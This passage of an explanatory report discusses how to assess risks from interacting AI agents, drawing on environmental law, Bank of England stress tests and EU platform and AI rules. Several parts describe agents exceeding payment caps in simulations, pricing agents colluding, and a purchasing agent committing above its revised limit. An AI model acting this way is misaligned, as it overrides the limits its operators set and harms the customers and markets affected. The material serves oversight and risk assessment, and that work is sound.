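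This kind of error is likely when a model makes everybody too similar. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the result an "average persona". A simulation with this flaw would leave out the few persistent cheats who matter most to the retailer. One remedy is to require a simulation to match several observed patterns at once, an idea that *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) takes from older simulation research. The retailer could check the simulation against both the total number of claims and how they are spread among customers.

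Simulations of pricing programs can be roughly compared with the German petrol market. Calvano and colleagues' simulation got the direction of the change right, since margins rose where two neighbouring stations had probably both adopted pricing software. It could not have predicted the size of the increase or the delay of about a year before it.

### What an assessment can honestly claim

In its impact assessment, the retailer could describe the model versions, the instructions, the simulated customer's behaviour and the number of runs. It could then report, for example, that the five agents exceeded the cap in 16 of 20 runs without a check in the payment software and in none of the 20 runs with one. It should also list what it varied, such as the wording of instructions, and what it didn't, such as whether customers used their own agents. The result would justify installing the check, but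 not claiming that customers will never be overpaid.

Even within the simulation, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16.1%, by the method that Ma and colleagues use. The retailer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore recommends provoking failures, for instance by adding a faulty agent or cutting off a tool, instead of waiting for them to occur in repeated runs under normal conditions.

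The institute also proposes a safety factor, n, for the gap between simulation and reality. If the failure rate in simulation is p, the assessor plans for a rate of p × n. The factor is larger when the simulation tries to imitate something complicated. A rate of 2% and a factor of 5 would give 10%. But if the simulation produced no failures, p × n is zero whatever n is. Multiplying the upper limit for p would be more cautious. After 20 clean runs, that gives 16.1% × 5, or about 80%, which mainly shows that 20 runs are too few. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is about 1.3% and the planning figure about 6%.

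The choice of n is still a judgement, so the Gradient Institute recommends gathering evidence in four stages: simplified simulations, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a limited pilot with real users, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before it continues. A pilot can mislead because staff usually watch it more closely than they will watch the finished system, and may correct problems that would otherwise spread.

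The retailer can get one of the missing numbers without a pilot. Its existing records should show how many customers complained to three or more departments within a few months. That number may rise once customers discover that each agent pays separately, so the retailer would have to keep counting after the agents go into service.

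## Assessments that cover more than one actor

The retailer can simulate its five agents because it owns them, but no employer, bookseller or petrol station could simulate its whole market. Other fields have long had to deal with harm that independent parties cause together, and some have given the assessment to a body that can consider those parties as a group. Success has been mixed, both in getting information from the parties and in acting on the findings.

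### Rivers and cumulative effects

Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day before algae overgrow it, and ten factories apply at the same time to release 15 kilograms a day each. Each developer compares the river with and without its own factory and correctly reports a rise of 15 kilograms a day. If the authority approves all ten, the river receives 150 kilograms a day, 50 more than it can absorb.

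A cumulative effects assessment adds a project's effects to those of other projects. A 1978 rule of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required US agencies to include past, present and "reasonably foreseeable" future actions, whoever carried them out. The other nine applications were foreseeable, so every assessment should have arrived at a total of 150 kilograms. The EU's rules for individual projects only require developers to consider existing and approved projects, which leaves out the nine applications still waiting for a decision.

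In both systems the assessment still concerns one project, and the people who write it know little about other developers' plans. Cooper and Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements in 2002 and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects and fewer than one in five discussed them. In 2006 two Canadian specialists, Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig, argued that cumulative assessment as Canada practised it might be doing more harm than good. One of their reasons was that it took place inside project assessments, which focus on getting a project approved.

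The United States has since moved away from the wider comparison. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, and in May of that year the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. One reason was that the agency had no authority over those projects. By the same reasoning, the retailer's assessment could leave out its customers' shopping assistants because the retailer has no authority over them.

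Strategic environmental assessment gives the work to a body with more authority. Since 2001, EU law has required public authorities to assess many of the plans that set the terms for later projects, such as a regional plan for industry or waste. The authority must compare reasonable alternatives and monitor the plan's effects. In the example, it could decide that the river has room for six factories before anyone applies to build one. The European Commission's 2019 evaluation found that the law had helped bring environmental concerns into planning, though its influence varied. But the method requires a plan, and nobody draws up a plan for how many shopping assistants may write to a retailer.

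The US Clean Water Act comes closest to a joint limit. For a polluted river, the state calculates the most it can take in a day and divides that among the sources:

total limit = factories and other permit holders + diffuse sources such as farms + margin of safety

If the limit is 100 kilograms, with 30 allotted to farms and 10 kept as a margin, the ten factories get 6 kilograms each. In a 2013 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, state officials reported that 83% of these plans had met their targets for permit holders, but only 20% had met those for diffuse sources. The gap exists partly because pollution from a pipe is easier to measure than run-off from a field, and partly because factories need permits that the authorities can enforce, while the Act relies largely on voluntary measures by farmers. The calculation covers both groups equally well, but the shares protect the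 river only where somebody can enforce them.

### Testing one bank and testing the system

Banks have a similar problem in a crisis. Suppose ten investment funds each plan to borrow an extra £1 billion from the same bank if markets fall, and the bank would lend only £3 billion more in total. Each fund passes its own stress test because it counts on the loan. The bank also passes because it can refuse to lend, but together the funds would be £7 billion short.

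Ordinary stress tests examine one firm or one type of firm. The Bank of England's own models can cover the whole financial system, but they don't capture well how firms behave under stress. Its system-wide exploratory scenario, run with three other regulators, combined the two approaches (Bank of England, 2024). About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The participants accounted for more than 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts).

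The firms received a two-week scenario in which geopolitical tensions cause a sudden market shock and a hedge fund collapses, along with daily figures for about 40 prices and other market measures. In the first round, each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and what it would do. The Bank compared the answers, scaled them up to the size of the market and looked for cases where one firm was relying on another to do something it would not do. It then made the scenario more severe to reflect the firms' combined reactions. In the second round, it met the firms, told them where their expectations might be wrong, and asked whether they would now act differently.

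The largest gap concerned repo, a short-term loan for which the borrower hands over bonds as security. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to raise cash urgently. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which every participating bank would have refused to lend more. The banks had money to lend, but most worried about which borrowers might fail. Refusing to lend more was prudent for each bank but made conditions worse for everyone else.

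Another gap involved the security that clearing houses demand against future losses. The banks that deal with them directly overestimated the increase, with a median forecast about nine times the clearing houses' own. Overestimating was safe in this scenario, but the banks did so because they assumed that the next crisis would resemble the last few. The same assumption could lead to an underestimate in a different crisis.

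The exercise also traced a chain that no participant could have seen in full. Pension schemes use special funds, often with borrowed money, to match their investments to the pensions they will owe. After the shock, these funds asked the schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their reserves. Many schemes raised the money by withdrawing it from other funds, and corporate bond funds then had to sell about £7 billion of assets. In the market for the safer sterling corporate bonds, pension investors, insurers and other funds wanted to sell about

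£4bn + £1.5bn + £1bn = £6.5bn

while banks were willing to hold about £4 billion, most of it at only five banks. Some other investors would have bought, but too slowly to prevent a sharp fall in prices.

The gilt market held up better, although sales used about 70% of what the banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms. This result was already out of date when the Bank published it. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were large borrowers. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, with banks cutting repo to hedge funds by 10%, could by then cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the original figure. An assessment of the whole system can go out of date even if the rules and the scenario stay the same, just as the retailer's assessment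 did when the retailer added a third agent.

The answers were also only what firms said they would do, and the Bank warns against treating the results as a forecast. The gaps between firms' expectations are firmer evidence because they come from comparing two firms' answers to the same question. Some of the authorities can act on the findings. For example, the Bank has been setting up a way to lend directly to pension schemes, insurers and similar institutions when the gilt market is in severe trouble.

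A second exercise covers private markets, which include loans and company stakes that investors don't trade on an exchange. In June 2026 firms received a scenario of a severe five-year global recession, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). The final report is due in early 2027.

### What central banks have done about AI trading agents

Neither exercise was designed to test AI agents, but the Bank's officials have discussed how to do that since at least 2024. That May, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, proposed testing trading algorithms in "multi-agent sandbox environments". Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported that he also wanted stress scenarios created with adversarial methods, which search for the conditions that make an algorithm behave worst.

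By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations of its own. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said tests would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the Bank was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents' goals, and of using circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market.

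The joint project is called Logos, and its agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported in November that the committee still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 46% of those that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. So there is still time to test, although Breeden has warned that things could change quickly.

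Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that customers' agents could speed up a run on a bank (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The same month, Hall warned that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

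So far this work is mostly research, warnings and proposals. A natural next step would be a system-wide exercise in which firms submit the agents they use. This exercise could be more accurate than the 2024 one in one respect, because the Bank could run the agents instead of asking people to predict what they would do in a crisis. The Bank would need to repeat the test whenever firms changed models, and trading firms would have to trust it with software they guard closely.

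### Online platforms and general-purpose models

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires assessments of systemic risk but leaves them to individual companies. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess risks that stem from its own service or from how people use it, such as illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. It must do this at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect.

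The article covers a good deal of interaction within one service. The provider must consider how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems influence these risks, and how outsiders might deliberately manipulate the service, including through automated means such as networks of bots. But suppose a false story about a polling station starts on one platform, a video service recommends clips about it, and a search engine then ranks it highly because so many people are looking for it. Each company could describe its own part correctly without estimating how much its output adds to the next company's input. Article 35 lists cooperation with other providers as one possible way to reduce a risk once a company has found it.

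The companies published their first reports in late 2024. A March 2025 review by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and a coalition of civil society groups found too little attention to risks from platform design, and too little data to judge whether the countermeasures worked. If a report doesn't measure the effects of one platform's recommendations, nobody can use it to work out how those recommendations affect a second platform.

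Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators and the Commission must also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks. The first came out in November 2025. An overview can show that many platforms face the same risk, but tracing a story from one service to the next requires data from both. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from several platforms to study systemic risks, but this depends on the companies' cooperation or on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

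The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about interaction. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, or to fail to coordinate with them. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider the kind of behaviour that Anthropic and Vaid found in their experiments.

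The developer is well placed to test copies of its own model together and to warn its customers about the results. It can't easily test how the model behaves with a competitor's unreleased model, or in a retailer's workflow it has never seen. The four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Higher petrol prices or an applicant's rejection by every employer would not obviously belong to any of them. Developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders have little basis for judging how thoroughly developers test interaction.

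### Where one organisation's reach ends

The framework of Reid and colleagues sorts groups of agents into three tiers, by the least amount of shared governance between any two that interact. The retailer could find itself in all of them:

| Tier | The retailer's case | Who can test the agents together | Where the retailer's reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Its five complaints agents | The retailer | At agents that belong to customers or suppliers |
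| Several organisations share rules | Its agents and a delivery company's, under a contract | The two companies jointly | At the delivery company's models, instructions and logs |
| Open environment | A stranger's shopping assistant | Nobody, without the stranger's cooperation | At its own software and its choice of whom to deal with |

A single outside agent moves a system out of the first tier, so the retailer's complaints service is in the third tier as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it.

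Reid and colleagues illustrate the second tier with a company whose purchasing agent negotiates for servers in an online marketplace. The company authorises 20,000 dollars, notices partway through that it meant 10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within a single company, staff could reverse the transaction. In the marketplace, the seller may already be shipping the servers, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its authority again just before it committed. The marketplace could also have provided a cooling-off period, which no buyer can impose by itself.

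Shared rules can also make joint tests compulsory. Without joint tests, a company can only test against its own imitations of the other company's agents, which Reid and colleagues consider less valid. The rules should also define terms such as "deadline", because the companies could otherwise misread each other's records, as the Dutch benefits agencies could.

Where several sellers use one marketplace, its operator is often best placed to see how they interact. Amazon could have seen both booksellers' prices for *The Making of a Fly* and paused the listings at 1,000 dollars, without knowing either pricing rule. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared rules require monitoring for collusion, because sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to look for the cause. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale may also be reluctant to look.

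In the open tier, even the number of parties can be hard to establish. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. That averages 88 agents per person, so praise from 50 agents could be the opinion of one owner. Systems that would tie each agent to a responsible person are still immature, and nobody can force every agent to join one.

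That leaves an organisation with two main options. It can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile stranger could do little damage, or it can give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. For the retailer, the first is clearly better at present, because a cap in the payment software works against any shopping assistant, whoever made it.

The framework helps more with identifying who can act than with choosing what to do, since Reid and colleagues don't rank the controls or recommend policies. The tiers also fit contracts better than public law. Two German petrol stations have no agreement about their pricing programs, so they resemble the open tier. Yet a legislature could let the authority that already collects their prices act on that data, whether or not the stations agreed.

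### Cost, confidentiality and responsibility

Assessing a whole system is expensive. The Bank of England's first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, which is far too slow for agents whose models change every few months. A central body does at least save work compared with private arrangements. If 50 firms all had to exchange information with one another, they would need

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

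separate exchanges, while a central body needs 50. Most joint assessments would also be much smaller. The retailer and the delivery company could connect test versions of their agents and try a few dozen late, lost and broken parcels. The full-scale version makes sense for markets where a failure would hurt people who had no part in it.

Firms can give information to an authority without giving it to one another, which weakens the objection about confidentiality. In the private markets exercise, only findings about the whole system will become public, as the hedge fund industry body AIMA assured its members. A regulator that tested hiring products with invented applications could likewise publish only the combined result. Combining results protects confidentiality less well in small groups. If an authority publishes the total for two petrol stations, each owner can subtract its own figure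 and learn the other's. Because the individual figures are secret, outsiders also have to trust the authority's calculations.

Joint assessments are harder when the actors are competitors, because exchanging pricing plans, even for a safety test, may break competition law. Competitors can avoid this by giving their plans to an authority instead, but the authority must be careful about what it tells them. The Bank made the system safer by telling funds that banks might not lend to them. But if a competition authority told two petrol stations that each would match the other's price cuts within a minute, both would have a good reason never to cut prices. The authority should test the pricing programs itself and tell each owner only whether its own program needs to change.

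The most serious objection is that when everybody takes part in an assessment, nobody may feel responsible for the result. GDPR Recital 92 allows several organisations to share a DPIA but doesn't say who should lead it. Experience with American rivers suggests that each party needs an enforceable share of the limit. A contract between the retailer and the delivery company could cap what each company's agents may pay for one lost parcel and let either company stop the exchange at once. It could also require the retailer to compensate the customer first and settle with the delivery company afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose agent was at fault.
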